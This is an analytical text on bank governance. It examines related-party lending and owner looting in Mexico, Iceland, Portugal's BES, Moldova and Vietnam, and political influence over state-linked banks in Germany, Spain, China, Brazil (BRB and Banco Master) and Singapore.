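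|---|---|---|
| Average interest rate after inflation, floating-rate peso loans | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Loans with collateral | 84% | 53% |
| Loans with a personal guarantee | 66% | 48% |
| Loans that defaulted | 37% | 66% |
| Average recovery on bad loans | 46% | 27% |
| Average recovery on bad loans without collateral | 42% | 26% |

When La Porta and colleagues compared borrowers of similar size, debt and profitability, related borrowers still paid about 4 percentage points less interest and were 33 to 35 percentage points more likely to default.

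Related loans made after the devaluation, when the bankers already knew about the crisis, defaulted about as often as earlier ones. This weakens the argument that related loans were safe in ordinary recessions and did badly only because this one was so severe, with failing banks leaving their owners' companies without the lender that knew them best. The banks also gave their best terms to related individuals and private companies, even though these defaulted more often than related companies on the stock market. That is hard to explain if the banks were using inside knowledge to find good borrowers, but it makes sense if the owners were taking money out, because an owner usually has a larger share of a private company than of a listed one.

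The evidence comes from one country with weak courts, poor supervision and generous deposit insurance. The 2003 article by La Porta and colleagues is more cautious than the working paper and finds looting only in "some important settings". The data could also miss loans to people who secretly borrowed on an owner's behalf, which would make related lending look smaller than it was. Most of the owners lost their banks but kept their industrial companies, so once a bank was worth little, the threat of losing it did little to discipline its owner.

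### Iceland's owners as borrowers

Iceland had stronger institutions than Mexico, but its three largest banks also lent heavily to their owners before all three collapsed in October 2008. According to the World Bank's summary of the April 2010 report by Iceland's Special Investigation Commission, at least 20 percent of the banks' loans had gone to six groups of related parties, each with a stake of 10 percent or more in one of the banks. Creditors later recovered only 4 to 6 percent of these loans. Without a recovery rate for unrelated borrowers, it is unclear how much worse the owners were than other borrowers in a collapsing economy.

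In 2007 Baugur, an investment group that owned retail chains, took control of the bank Glitnir through another company. Over the next three months, Glitnir's lending to Baugur and its related parties rose from 30 percent of the bank's capital base to nearly 90 percent. The legal limit was 25 percent. By the end of that year, Baugur and 12 connected businesses owed the three banks 5.7 billion euros, more than half of the banks' combined equity.

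The supervisor had to prove that borrowers were connected before it could apply the limit to them as a group. Otherwise, each borrower had a separate allowance of 25 percent. At Landsbanki, another of the three banks, the supervisor failed to have the two largest shareholders treated as connected, although they had bought the bank together a few years earlier. Iceland has since reversed the burden of proof, so a borrower or shareholder who disputes a connection must disprove it.

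### Banco Espírito Santo and the ring-fence

In Portugal, the supervisor found out about the owner's debts while the bank was still open and tried to ring-fence the bank, which means setting rules to keep its money from flowing to the rest of its owner's group. The bank, Banco Espírito Santo (BES), was the country's third-largest. The Espírito Santo family's holding company, Espírito Santo International (ESI), was in Luxembourg, beyond the Portuguese supervisor's authority. Below it were Espírito Santo Financial Group (ESFG), which held the bank, and a separate set of companies in property, tourism, farming, mining and health. The group had about 300 companies in almost 50 countries. Ricardo Salgado, the head of the family, ran both the group and the bank.

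The bank had assets of about 81 billion euros, while the holding company for the non-financial businesses had about 4 billion. When those businesses lost money after 2008 and outside lenders withdrew, the family turned to the bank and its customers. *Lessons from the collapse of two banks in Portugal* (Nunes and Lagoa, 2023) describes the methods, drawing partly on the parliamentary inquiry's final report. BES branches sold an investment fund that put almost all of its money into the group's debt. When the securities regulator forced the fund to spread its investments in 2013, the branches began selling the group's debt directly. Portugal Telecom, in which BES was a shareholder, put 900 million euros, 90 percent of its cash, into the group's debt. BES also lent to a small bank in Panama owned by ESFG, and the Panamanian bank bought ESI's debt.

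By the end of 2013, BES and its subsidiaries had more than 5 billion euros of exposure to the group's non-financial businesses, both directly and through customers. The bank's core capital was 6.1 billion euros, so a limit of 25 percent of that capital would have allowed about 1.5 billion. But such a limit covers only what the bank itself has at risk, and customers held much of the group's debt.

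The Bank of Portugal, the central bank and supervisor, discovered part of the problem in November 2013 while examining the finances of 12 large corporate borrowers. ESI had left 1.3 billion euros of debt out of its accounts. Carlos da Silva Costa, the central bank's governor, described what followed in his *Address to the Banco Espírito Santo and Grupo Banco Espírito Santo parliamentary inquiry* (2014). On 3 December, the Bank of Portugal ordered ESFG to eliminate any exposure to ESI that lacked sound guarantees. ESFG also had to set up an account, funded from outside the financial group, with enough money to repay the bank's retail customers who held ESI's debt. If it did not do both, it had to set aside money for the losses, and the auditors put the amount at 700 million euros.

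The alternative weakened the order because the 700 million euros ESFG had to set aside came from the financial side, which the ring-fence was supposed to protect. If the money had come from outside, the family's other businesses would have paid the customers.

The Bank of Portugal also banned the sale of the non-financial companies' debt to retail customers and, on a date Costa did not give, told BES to create a committee on related-party transactions. The committee was to control loans and other significant dealings with directors, with anyone who held more than 2 percent of the bank, and with companies in such a shareholder's group. The 2 percent threshold was much stricter than the 10 percent many countries use, and on paper BES then had every control in the Basel principles.

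The group continued to use the bank despite the ring-fence. According to Nunes and Lagoa, BES responded by selling its customers other products, including preferred shares, that were in effect the group's debt. In Salgado's last six weeks in charge, BES issued bonds that an intermediary, Eurofin, used to buy the group's debt and pay off some of the customers who held it. The bank lost about 750 million euros as a result. BES also gave Venezuelan investors letters promising to support the group's debt. Costa told the inquiry that the bond scheme, which ran through a Swiss intermediary and companies abroad, had served to bypass the ring-fence.

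On 30 July 2014, BES reported a loss of 3,577 million euros for the first half of the year. It had set aside about 4.25 billion for losses, of which some 3.5 billion related to the family's businesses. Four days later the Bank of Portugal closed BES, moved its deposits and sound assets to a new bank, and left the shareholders with the rest. Different controls had failed at different times:

| Date | Control | How it failed |
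|---|---|---|
| 2008 to November 2013 | Information on related parties | ESI's accounts were false, and neither the auditors nor the bank's directors reported it |
| 2013 | Limits on exposure | BES branches sold the group's debt to customers, where the limits did not apply |
| From 3 December 2013 | Ring-fence | ESFG set aside 700 million euros, and the group kept raising money through new products |
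| First half of 2014 | Approval without the owner | The order for a related-party committee did not prevent the bond scheme or the letters to investors |
| 10 July 2014 | Reporting | BES told investors that it had 2.1 billion euros of spare capital to absorb losses on the group, and the loss announced on 30 July used it all up |

The related-party committee may have had little chance of stopping the bond scheme, because such committees review the deals that staff bring to them. When the bank's counterparties are intermediaries and companies abroad, staff can present a deal as one with unrelated parties.

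### Who was responsible for the failure

Costa was defending his own institution, so his account of its conduct needs checking against other sources. The parliamentary inquiry took five months and held 55 hearings. Its preliminary report called the Bank of Portugal "overly cautious" and its performance less than desirable, according to Central Banking's *Bank of Portugal was ‘overly cautious’ intervening in BES*.

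The dates support some of this criticism. On 1 August 2013, the rival bank BPI gave the supervisor an assessment of the Espírito Santo group that focused on ESI. The ring-fencing order came four months later. Nunes and Lagoa date a ring-fencing decision to July 2013, which would mean the supervisor began to act before it received BPI's assessment. Costa's date is more plausible for the main order, because that order responded to a discovery made in November. By Costa's dates, the supervisor left the family in charge of the bank for more than seven months after learning that its holding company had hidden 1.3 billion euros of debt.

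In *Initial Address by Governor Carlos da Silva Costa*, Costa (2017) further defended the central bank to parliament after television reports revealed that its staff had written a note in November 2013 about whether BES's directors were fit for their posts. He said that the central bank had used BPI's document in its investigation, and that nobody else had reported the false accounts before its own inspectors found them. He also said it lacked the firm proof that the law and the courts required to remove a director. The central bank used informal pressure instead, and in April 2014 Salgado presented a plan for the family to leave the bank's management. The law may have been as restrictive as Costa claimed, but warning the family months before it left gave it time to use the bank again, so a supervisor's ability to remove an owner quickly matters as much as its ability to detect the problem.

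The supervisor depended on BES's board to carry out its orders, so the ring-fence relied on the cooperation of the people it was meant to restrain. Costa pointed out that the board had 25 members, most of them experienced bankers, and included representatives of other large shareholders. But Nunes and Lagoa cite accounts that its meetings were a formality to approve Salgado's decisions.

Costa called it "an illusion" to think that exposure limits could control related parties, because a bank is likely to judge its owner's finances leniently and the limits miss obligations outside its balance sheet. He suggested that Europe reconsider whether banks should belong to groups with large non-financial businesses.

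*Why Do Banks Collapse?* (Coutinho dos Santos and Garoupa, 2026) traces the trouble to the early 1990s, when the family regained BES, which the state had nationalized in 1975. In its account, Portuguese governments believed that a small economy needed large national groups to compete in Europe, and they wanted BES to be the financial arm of one. The group's political influence grew with its size, and supervisors ignored warning signs for two decades.

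Their main evidence is the bank's growth. They calculate how fast a bank can expand using only the profits it keeps, without reducing its ratio of equity to assets. With r for return on assets, b for the share of profits kept and e for the equity ratio, the rate is

g = (r × b) / (e − r × b)

In 1992 BES earned 1.01 percent on its assets, kept 44.8 percent of its profits and had an equity ratio of 6.24 percent, so its retained profits could support growth of 7.8 percent without lowering that ratio. It grew by 24.2 percent. By 2001 the equity ratio had fallen to 3.64 percent. From 1992 to 2013 the differences between actual and sustainable growth add up to about 137 percentage points.

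These figures show that the bank grew fast, but they explain its collapse less well. By the end of 2013 the equity ratio had recovered to 8.75 percent, higher than when the family took over. Fast growth made BES large enough to finance the rest of the group, but losses on the group's debt used up its capital in 2014. One of the article's supporting figures, a share issue of 8.1 billion euros in 1995, also cannot be right. Equity was 4.9 percent of assets that year, so the bank would have needed assets of at least 166 billion, about twice what it had in 2013.

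The historical argument is more convincing on ownership than on growth. From the start, the family owned both a bank and other businesses that might need the bank's money, and the supervisor accepted this. The 2008 crisis then made those businesses need it. Coutinho dos Santos and Garoupa note that BES turned down the public capital that Portugal's international lenders made available from 2011, although several other large banks took it. They attribute this to pride and fear of stigma. The family also had good reason not to want the state as a shareholder, because it depended on the bank for money.

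### When the owner is hidden

The supervisor knew who controlled BES, but other owners have hidden their control by using nominees, who hold shares in their own names and follow someone else's instructions. In Moldova, anyone who wanted 5 percent or more of a bank had to pass a fit-and-proper test, a supervisor's check on whether a person may own a large stake in a bank or help run it. In 2012 Unibank's only shareholder sold the whole bank to 22 buyers, each of whom took less than 5 percent. Investigators later concluded that the same group had secretly gained control of Unibank and two other banks. The banks lent to the group's companies, using loans from one bank to repay loans from another. In 2014 about a billion dollars, some 12 percent of Moldova's annual output, turned out to be missing.

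The largest known case is Saigon Commercial Bank in Vietnam, where the law limited an individual to 5 percent of a bank's shares. Prosecutors said the property developer Truong My Lan controlled more than 90 percent through relatives, employees and other nominees, and that about 93 percent of the bank's lending went to her and her companies. In April 2024, a court in Ho Chi Minh City convicted her of embezzling 304 trillion dong (about $12.5 billion) and put the total damage at about $27 billion. In a second trial that October, a court convicted her of defrauding some 36,000 people who had bought bonds from companies in her group.

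The central bank had inspected Saigon Commercial Bank years earlier, but the head of the inspection team, Do Thi Nhan, took $5.2 million in bribes to conceal its findings. She received a life sentence, and other officials were also convicted. The court sentenced Truong My Lan to death, and an appeals court upheld the sentence in December 2024. In June 2025 Vietnam abolished the death penalty for embezzlement, so her sentence became life imprisonment.

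Owners can also avoid the rules without hiding their shares if their banks lend to each other's owners. Nunes and Lagoa report that BES and another Portuguese bank, BANIF, each lent to companies connected with the other's shareholders. This had much the same effect as if each bank had lent to its own owners. The supervisor noticed and deducted the loans from the banks' capital, but did not firmly prohibit them. Auditors had found the same arrangement at some of Mexico's failed banks.

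Moldova and Ukraine, like Iceland, have responded by putting the burden of proof on the shareholder or borrower. This helps a supervisor who suspects a connection but cannot trace it through companies in several countries. In Ukraine, investigators had found that 97 percent of the loans at PrivatBank, one of the country's largest banks, were to parties connected with its owners. Shifting the burden does little good if the inspector has taken a bribe or, as Costa said of Portugal, if the courts narrow the supervisor's powers.

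### Nigeria's proposal to separate parents from lending

In June 2026, Nigeria's central bank proposed stricter rules for financial holding companies, the parent companies of many of the country's banks. ThisDay's *CBN Seeks to Curb Parent Companies’ Influence on Banks’ Lending Decisions* (2026) reports that the rules would bar a parent from taking part in approving its bank's loans, instructing the bank's directors or staff, or interfering in the bank's daily business. They would also bar the managers and directors of each company from attending the other's board meetings.

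The Basel principles bar a director with a conflict of interest from decisions about the owner's own loans. The Nigerian draft would keep the parent out of all the bank's credit decisions, so it would matter less whether anyone had identified a borrower as a related party. But the draft would also require the parent to own at least 51 percent of each subsidiary. The central bank wants this rule to make clear who controls a bank and is accountable for it. The rule would also guarantee the parent enough votes to elect the bank's board, so the directors would have to refuse instructions from the company that can replace them.

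Another provision of the Nigerian draft, which depends less on the directors' courage, would have the supervisor treat a bank's loan to its parent as a return of capital and deduct all of it from the bank's capital. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 billion naira and needs 9 billion to meet its minimum. Under a 25 percent limit, it could lend its parent 2 billion and still count 10 billion as capital. Under the draft, its capital would fall to 8 billion, so it would have to raise another billion or refuse the loan. As ThisDay describes it, the deduction applies to loans to the holding company itself. An owner could still seek money through a company outside the holding company, or by selling bonds to the bank's depositors.

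## State-linked banks

The families behind the Mexican and Portuguese banks wanted money for their own companies, while a government that controls a bank may want cheap mortgages for voters, credit for a struggling industry or a favour for a political ally. It can usually describe these loans as public policy, and sometimes they are good policy. The bank's risk committee has to judge loans that nobody expects to earn a normal return.

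### Votes without losses

A state that owns a whole bank has 100 percent of both the control rights and the cash-flow rights, so on paper it has no excess control rights. But the politicians who exercise that control personally bear almost none of the bank's losses, whereas the founder at the top of the pyramid in the earlier example bore 13 percent. Suppose that a region with 3 million taxpayers owns a bank, and its governor has the bank lend 300 million dollars to a factory that later closes without repaying anything. The loss comes to 100 dollars for each taxpayer, including the governor. If the loan keeps the factory open until after an election that the governor narrowly wins, it benefits the governor far more than the 100-dollar loss hurts.

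Politicians also gain little from a bank's long-term survival. A family may turn down a profitable gamble because it wants to pass the bank on to its children, but a governor cannot leave the bank to heirs, and its future profits will go into a successor's budget.

Several studies have found that politics influences lending by state banks. *The effects of government ownership on bank lending* (Sapienza, 2004) found that state-owned banks in Italy charged companies about 0.44 percentage points less interest than private banks charged similar companies, and less still where the party affiliated with the bank's chair was stronger. *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (Khwaja and Mian, 2005) found that companies in Pakistan with a politician among their directors borrowed 45 percent more than other companies and had default rates 50 percent higher. Only government banks favored these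 companies. *Politicians and banks* (Dinç, 2005) found that government-owned banks in large emerging markets increased their lending in election years by about 11 percent of their loan portfolios, relative to private banks.

A bank can make such loans and still look safe. Depositors seldom run from a bank that the state supports, and a government can replace lost equity with public money. A z-score calculated from the accounts improves with the new equity, whoever paid for it. This may be one reason why Laeven and Levine found no separate effect of state ownership on risk. State support can also let a bank keep lending in a slump, when private banks cut back. A risk committee can estimate the cost of such loans, but it has no good way to decide whether the public benefit justifies it.

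The government may also write the rules for the bank's supervisor. In a 2018 speech, *Banking Regulatory Powers Should Be Ownership Neutral*, Urjit Patel, then governor of India's central bank, complained that the law did not let the central bank remove directors or managers of state-controlled banks, as it could at private banks. Punjab National Bank, a state-controlled bank, had just disclosed a fraud of about 2 billion dollars. The supervisor is a risk officer's last resort, but at these banks it had to persuade the government to remove directors the government had chosen.

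### Politicians on the board

Germany's regional governments and savings banks owned the Landesbanken, large regional banks that lost heavily on American mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008. Ministers, mayors and other officials sat on their supervisory boards. *Subprime crisis and board (in-)competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) used the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks to score each member on 14 signs of competence, such as experience in finance or management. Members at state-owned banks had much less of this experience than those at private banks. Banks whose boards knew less about finance also lost more in the crisis.

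With 29 banks, the effect of the directors' lack of expertise is hard to separate from the effects of the state banks' other differences. The European Commission made Germany end public guarantees on new Landesbank debt from July 2005. Many Landesbanks borrowed heavily while the guarantees still applied and then needed somewhere to invest the money. A board of experienced bankers might have asked harder questions about mortgage securities, but it would have faced the same pressure to invest.

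Spain's savings banks, the cajas, gave politicians even more control relative to what they stood to lose. Cajas had no shareholders. Regional and local governments shared control with representatives of depositors, employees and founding institutions, so politicians could dominate a bank in which neither they nor their governments owned a stake. Regional governments also supervised the cajas jointly with the Bank of Spain and had a say over their mergers.

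Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, found that cajas whose chairs had no banking experience or postgraduate education lent more to property developers before the crisis and had more bad loans once it began. Political connections were also associated with worse results. As in the German study, a poorly qualified chair may have been a symptom of a badly run bank as well as a cause of its losses.

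If the main problem is ignorance, a supervisor can reject unqualified candidates, and a government can appoint retired bankers instead of mayors. If it is loyalty, qualifications will help much less, because an expert who owes the post to a minister still has a reason to approve the minister's loans. The German and Spanish results fit ignorance better than loyalty, since expertise mattered. Sapienza's finding points to loyalty, because a chair's knowledge of banking would not explain why interest rates followed the local strength of the chair's party.

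### Party committees in Chinese banks

In China the state holds most of the shares in the largest banks, mainly through the Ministry of Finance and Central Huijin, a state investment company. The Communist Party also has a committee inside each bank, made up of executives and other senior officials who belong to the Party. The committee's secretary is normally also the chair of the board, and other members hold seats on the board or in top management. At the largest banks the Party's personnel department selects the leaders before the board and shareholders formally appoint them.

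In 2017, the large state banks wrote into their articles of association that the board must hear the Party committee's opinion before deciding a major matter. A Party regulation published in January 2020 requires the same of state companies in general, on matters such as strategy, large investments and reorganisations.

At such a bank, a plan to double property lending would go first to the Party committee, in a meeting led by the person who will later chair the board meeting. It would then go to the board's risk committee and the full board. By then, a director who belongs to the Party could object only by opposing a position their superiors have taken, and Party rules require members to carry out majority decisions even if they disagree. Independent directors from outside the Party can still object, but they see the plan late and cannot outvote the others. The risk committee keeps all the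 functions that the Basel Committee recommends, but it mostly applies them to how the bank carries out decisions that have already been made.

The Chinese government sometimes announces state banks' risk appetite. In June 2020 it told the financial system to give up 1.5 trillion yuan of profit that year to help businesses, partly through cheaper loans. In October 2024 the housing minister said banks would raise their credit for approved unfinished housing projects to 4 trillion yuan by the end of the year. Local governments had proposed the projects. A CRO at a state bank could check the quality of each project, but was in no position to tell the bank to lend less to developers overall.

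Party control can still restrain managers. An executive who steals from the bank or lends to friends has to fear the Party's disciplinary inspectors, who have wider powers than any audit committee. In November 2024 a court gave Liu Liange, a former chair of Bank of China, a suspended death sentence for taking bribes of more than 121 million yuan and illegally granting loans of more than 3.3 billion yuan. But the inspectors caught Liu only after the loans were made, and he had also been the secretary of the bank's Party committee, who was supposed to lead its internal discipline. The officials who run China's banking supervisor belong to the same Party hierarchy as the bankers, so an order from the top reaches both.

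### Committees and risk officers at 185 Asian banks

*Risk governance and bank risk-taking behavior* (Abid, Gull and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison of risk governance at state and private banks. It covers 185 listed commercial banks in China and 11 other Asian countries from 2010 to 2017, of which 68 were state-owned. For each bank and year, it records whether the bank had a board risk committee, how many members the committee had, and how often it met. It also records whether the bank had a CRO and whether the CRO was independent, defined as sitting on the executive board and reporting directly to the board.

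They compared these facts with four kinds of risk. They measured credit risk by the ratio of bad-loan provisions to loans, liquidity risk by the ratio of loans to deposits, insolvency risk by the logarithm of the z-score, and operational risk by the standard deviation of the return on assets.

The state banks had more of the formal structures of risk governance than the private banks. About 90 percent had a risk committee, compared with 83 percent of private banks, and their committees were larger and met more often. They were also more likely to have a chief risk officer (92 percent versus 85 percent). But only 58 percent had an independent chief risk officer, compared with 67 percent of private banks, and the chief executive also chaired the board at 34 percent of state banks, compared with 5 percent of private banks.

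Across all the banks, those with a risk committee had lower risk on all four measures, although the result for operational risk was weak. The other four features of risk governance mostly went with lower risk too. Abid and colleagues then ran the regressions separately for private and state banks, which gave 20 results for each group (five features by four measures of risk). Risk was significantly lower at the 5 percent level in 13 of the 20 results for private banks, but in only 4 of the 20 for state banks. Abid and colleagues conclude that risk committees and CROs in state banks are largely symbolic and exist to satisfy outsiders.

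Counting significant results exaggerates the difference. The state group is smaller, so its estimates are less precise, and an effect of the same size is less likely to reach significance. The proper test is whether the two coefficients differ from each other:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients for the two groups and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. A result above about 2 or below −2 is significant. Abid and colleagues did not report this test, but their published figures are enough to calculate it. For an independent CRO and credit risk, it gives

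(−0.051 + 0.024) / √(0.017² + 0.009²) = −1.4.

The difference between state and private banks could therefore be due to chance. The table gives the results for all five features. Coefficients are in percentage points of loans, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level.

| Feature | Change in provisions, state banks | Change in provisions, private banks | Size of z for the difference |
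|---|---|---|---|
| Bank has a risk committee | +2.0 | +13.3 | 1.1 |
| Each additional committee member | −0.2* | −1.5* | 3.6 |
| Each additional meeting per year | −0.1 | −1.0* | 1.8 |
| Bank has a CRO | −4.9* | +4.4 | 2.3 |
| CRO is independent | −2.4* | −5.1* | 1.4 |

Two of the differences are significant. Larger committees were associated with lower credit risk mainly at private banks, while having a CRO was associated with lower credit risk only at state banks. For liquidity risk, most features had larger estimated benefits at private banks, but the estimated benefit of having a committee at all was much larger at state banks.

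Abid and colleagues also used a method like Mashamba and Gani's, which takes each bank's past risk into account. With this method, an independent CRO was associated with significantly lower risk on all four measures at state banks, as at private ones. This gives some support to an independent reporting line for the CRO, and it does not fit the idea that risk governance at state banks is only for show. However, one of the standard checks on the method gave p-values of almost exactly 1 for the state banks, which usually means that the model has too many instruments for so few banks and that the check has lost its power to detect a problem.

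Some of the published numbers also look wrong. The average ratio of market value to book value is 1.147 for all banks but about 1.02 for each of the two groups, which is impossible because an overall average must fall within the range of the group averages. The reported ratio is 16.8 points higher at private banks with a chief risk officer, although no bank in the sample has a ratio above 2.15. The same effect is 0.04 under the alternative method. The finding that risk governance improves performance only at private banks therefore deserves little weight.

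Even if the numbers are correct, the difference between state and private banks may partly be a difference between countries. China and India supply half of the state banks, while Bangladesh supplies 28 of the 117 private banks and only one state bank. Abid and colleagues repeated the analysis without these three countries, but only for all the banks together, not separately by owner. Banks also choose how strong to make their committees and CROs. A minister who cares about a bank's safety may both appoint a strong CRO and refrain from asking for bad loans, so the CRO may not be what makes the bank safer.

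Other research on Asia is more favourable to committees. Lee and Hooy (2020), whom Abid and colleagues cite, found that board monitoring committees reduced risk-taking at state-owned banks. The evidence as a whole suggests that a government owner may weaken a risk committee, but it does not show that committees are useless at state banks. Nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

### Banco de Brasília and Banco Master

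A recent case in Brazil shows how a state bank's controls can fail. The government of the Federal District, the territory around the capital, owns most of Banco de Brasília (BRB), and the district's governor chooses the bank's president. Paulo Henrique Costa was president until November 2025. The other bank in the case, Banco Master, was a private bank owned by the businessman Daniel Vorcaro.

Master grew quickly by selling certificates of deposit that paid far more interest than those at large banks. Brazil's deposit guarantee fund covers up to 250,000 reais per customer at each bank, so savers had little reason to ask how Master could afford the interest. Vorcaro's position was close to that of the owner in the earlier example, who gambles with insured deposits.

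BRB began buying large portfolios of loans from Master in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it would also buy 58 percent of Master's capital, and the district's legislature approved the purchase in August. Brazil's central bank rejected it on 3 September. On 18 November the central bank put Master into liquidation, citing a severe shortage of cash and serious violations of banking rules. At the same time, the federal police opened their operation against the two banks, and Costa lost the presidency of BRB.

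The deposit fund expected to pay about 41 billion reais to Master's customers, the largest payout in its history and around a third of its liquid resources. The central bank closed two connected banks in early 2026, which raised the estimate above 50 billion. Brazil's other banks finance the fund, so they and their customers bear this cost. Any loss on the assets BRB bought falls on BRB's shareholders, mainly the taxpayers of the Federal District.

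BRB's new management hired a law firm, Machado Meyer, and the investigators Kroll to find out how the purchases had happened. *Ex-presidente do BRB montou central de poder paralelo* (Sallum, 2026) described their final report in September. BRB had bought more than 20 billion reais (roughly 3.5 billion dollars) of assets from Master that lacked proper backing. Executives had deliberately split the purchases into tranches of up to 750 million reais, which would take at least 27 tranches, to avoid going to the board of directors. The board never properly discussed the total, although assets linked to Master made up about 83 percent of the money that moved through these operations in 2024 and 2025.

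The threshold of 750 million reais was sensibly meant to spare the board from reviewing routine deals, but it applied to each transaction separately. A rule that counted every purchase from the same seller over a year would have sent the second tranche to the board. The usual limit on exposure to a single borrower may not have helped either. A bank that buys thousands of consumer loans is formally exposed to thousands of consumers, but if the loans turn out to be worthless or fictitious, it has in effect lent to the seller.

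The investigators also concluded that Costa strongly influenced who sat on the bank's governance bodies and how they were run, and had created a climate of intimidation and retaliation against technical staff who disagreed. Their list of people in Costa's trusted group includes the director then responsible for controls and risk, and the board's chair at the time, who also coordinated the audit committee. If the list is right, every internal channel for reporting the purchases led to an ally of the president. Legally protecting risk officers from dismissal, as the EU requires, would have done little for staff working under a risk director who was on the president's side.

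According to the investigators, Costa knew by 5 May 2025 that the assets lacked adequate documents, but did not stop the purchases or tell the central bank. That date was about five weeks after BRB announced the takeover and four months before the central bank rejected it. The central bank's information may also have been unreliable. Gullino (2026), in *Vorcaro revisou e aprovou comunicados do BRB ao Banco Central*, reports that, according to the police, a law firm working for Master drafted BRB's statements to the central bank and Vorcaro reviewed and approved them.

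The investigation was independent of the people it criticises, but the bank's new managers paid for it, and they benefit if the blame falls on their predecessors. Its conclusions are not court judgments. The police reached similar conclusions in a 700-page report in October 2026. They formally accused Vorcaro, Costa and 13 others of financial crimes, as C-Level's *PF indicia Daniel Vorcaro e ex-presidente do BRB sob suspeita de crimes* (2026) reported. In Brazil such an accusation ends a police inquiry, but only prosecutors can bring a charge, and a court must then accept it.

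The police argue that repeated approvals by BRB's directors helped the purchases continue by postponing internal controls, relaxing them or making them ineffective. But the police judge each director separately, based on which papers the director received before each vote, how much time there was to read them, what the director's job was, and whether the director objected outside the minutes. A written objection may therefore protect the director who made it.

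The police found fraud in at least 12 billion reais of the assets that Master passed to BRB, according to Jornal de Brasília's *PF indicia Vorcaro e ex-presidente do BRB por crimes financeiros* (2026). They put BRB's loss at 2.7 billion reais, according to O Dia's *Mendonça dá 15 dias para PGR analisar indiciamento de Vorcaro* (2026). The loss may be smaller than the fraud because Master replaced some of the bad assets. In September the district's court of accounts froze up to 2.76 billion reais of property belonging to Costa and others in the group, in case they have to repay the money to the public treasury.

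The allegations about public officials rest on weaker evidence. Costa told the police that Ibaneis Rocha, then the district's governor, had ordered the deal together with Vorcaro, according to Correio do Povo's *Ex-presidente do BRB diz à PF que negócio com Master foi ordenado*. Rocha has denied negotiating it. Costa has an obvious interest in shifting responsibility upwards and had sought a plea bargain, which prosecutors rejected in June 2026 (Freitas, 2026, *PGR rejeita proposta de delação do ex-presidente do BRB*). He also said he was to run a new company of Vorcaro's after the sale, which would have given him a personal reason to want it.

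Another allegation concerns the central bank, which supervised Master. A legal adviser at Master had noted five names and the sums the bank should pay them, including 120,000 reais for a company linked to a relative of a central bank official, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Vorcaro fez pagamentos a irmão de mais um funcionário do BC* (2026). The central bank still rejected the takeover and closed Master, so any influence Vorcaro had there was not enough to save his bank.

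The main claims had this standing in late November 2026:

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Master was short of cash and had broken banking rules | Central bank | Official decision to liquidate the bank |
| BRB split its purchases to avoid the board, and staff who objected faced retaliation | Investigators hired by BRB | Finding of an outside investigation |
| At least 12 billion reais of the assets involved fraud | Federal police | Formal police accusation, not tested at trial |
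| The governor ordered the deal | Costa's statement to the police | Allegation, which Rocha denies |
| Master planned to pay a company linked to a central bank official's relative | Notes by Master's legal adviser | Press report |

Because of the people involved, the case is before the Supreme Court, which gave prosecutors 15 days from 4 November to respond to the police report. Prosecutors were preparing a first charge on 12 November, according to *Vorcaro pode se tornar réu no STF* (Gemin, 2026). The court's president kept Vorcaro in jail on 20 November, according to *Edson Fachin mantém prisão de Daniel Vorcaro, ex-dono do Banco Master* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil.

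The institutions handling the case are under scrutiny too. The police sent reports to the Supreme Court on ten of its justices whose names appear in data from Master, and four of the reports went on to the prosecutor-general, according to The Rio Times' *4 Brazil Justices’ Files Go to Prosecutor* (2026). A mention in the data is not evidence of wrongdoing. The prosecutor-general, Paulo Gonet, faces questions about contacts with Vorcaro and told the court in September that the two were not close, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Gonet analisa relatórios sobre ministros do STF pressionado por sua relação* (2026).

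The most important open question for risk governance is what the governor knew. If Costa acted without the governor's knowledge, a manager deceived the owner, and the board and its committees failed at the job regulators designed them to do. If the governor ordered the purchases, the directors would have had to defy the government that controlled their seats to stop them. Both versions are consistent with the investigators' main findings. The political connection matters in either case, because the governor chose Costa as president, which gave Costa the authority to do what the investigators describe.

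Brazil already had fairly strict formal rules on appointments to state companies when BRB bought the assets. A 2016 federal law bars ministers and recent party officials from these companies' boards, sets minimum qualifications, and requires a quarter of the directors to be independent. These rules are close to the remedies that the German and Spanish studies suggest, but they did not stop the purchase, perhaps because the people running the bank could keep the decisions away from the board.

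After the collapse, BRB briefly had to withhold information from its controlling owner. Its new president, Nelson Antônio de Souza, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the bank had sent the investigators' findings to the central bank, the securities regulator and the prosecutor-general. Under the Supreme Court's instructions, it could not give them to the district's former or current governor, according to Correio Popular's *Relatório de auditoria foi enviado para BC, PF, CVM e Supremo* (2026). A risk officer at a working bank normally cannot keep information from a controlling owner, as a court can after a scandal, so an owner who is part of the problem will probably learn of a complaint early.

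### DBS and Temasek

Singapore's DBS is the usual example of a state-linked bank that works well. The government set it up in 1968 as the Development Bank of Singapore to finance the country's industry. It is now the largest bank in Southeast Asia, consistently profitable and among the highest-rated in the world. Its largest shareholder, with about 28 percent of the shares, is Temasek, an investment company wholly owned by Singapore's finance ministry.

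DBS differs from BRB in several ways. Investors other than Temasek own more than two thirds of the bank, and its shares trade on the stock exchange, so a politically motivated loan would cost people who can complain or sell their shares. Temasek also stands between the ministers and the bank. It says that it does not direct the business decisions of the companies it owns, and that the government does not direct Temasek's. Its staff answer for the returns on a large portfolio, so they have a reason to dislike cheap loans to favoured borrowers. DBS also competes at home with two strong private banks, OCBC and UOB, so poor lending would soon show when its results are compared with theirs.

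The supervisor has also acted against the bank. After repeated failures of DBS's digital services, the Monetary Authority of Singapore raised the bank's capital requirement in 2022 and again in 2023. In November 2023 it barred DBS from new business ventures and non-essential IT changes for six months. DBS then cut the chief executive's variable pay for the year by 30 percent. The government could have sought a less public solution to protect the value of its shares.

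The formal separation is weaker than these facts suggest. Temasek's 28 percent stake in DBS is well above the thresholds researchers use for a controlling owner, and the Monetary Authority's chair has usually been a minister or former minister. The same small group of politicians therefore oversees both the bank's largest shareholder and its supervisor, which is the conflict of interest the Basel Committee warns about. The law would not make it very difficult for them to get DBS to lend to a favoured company.

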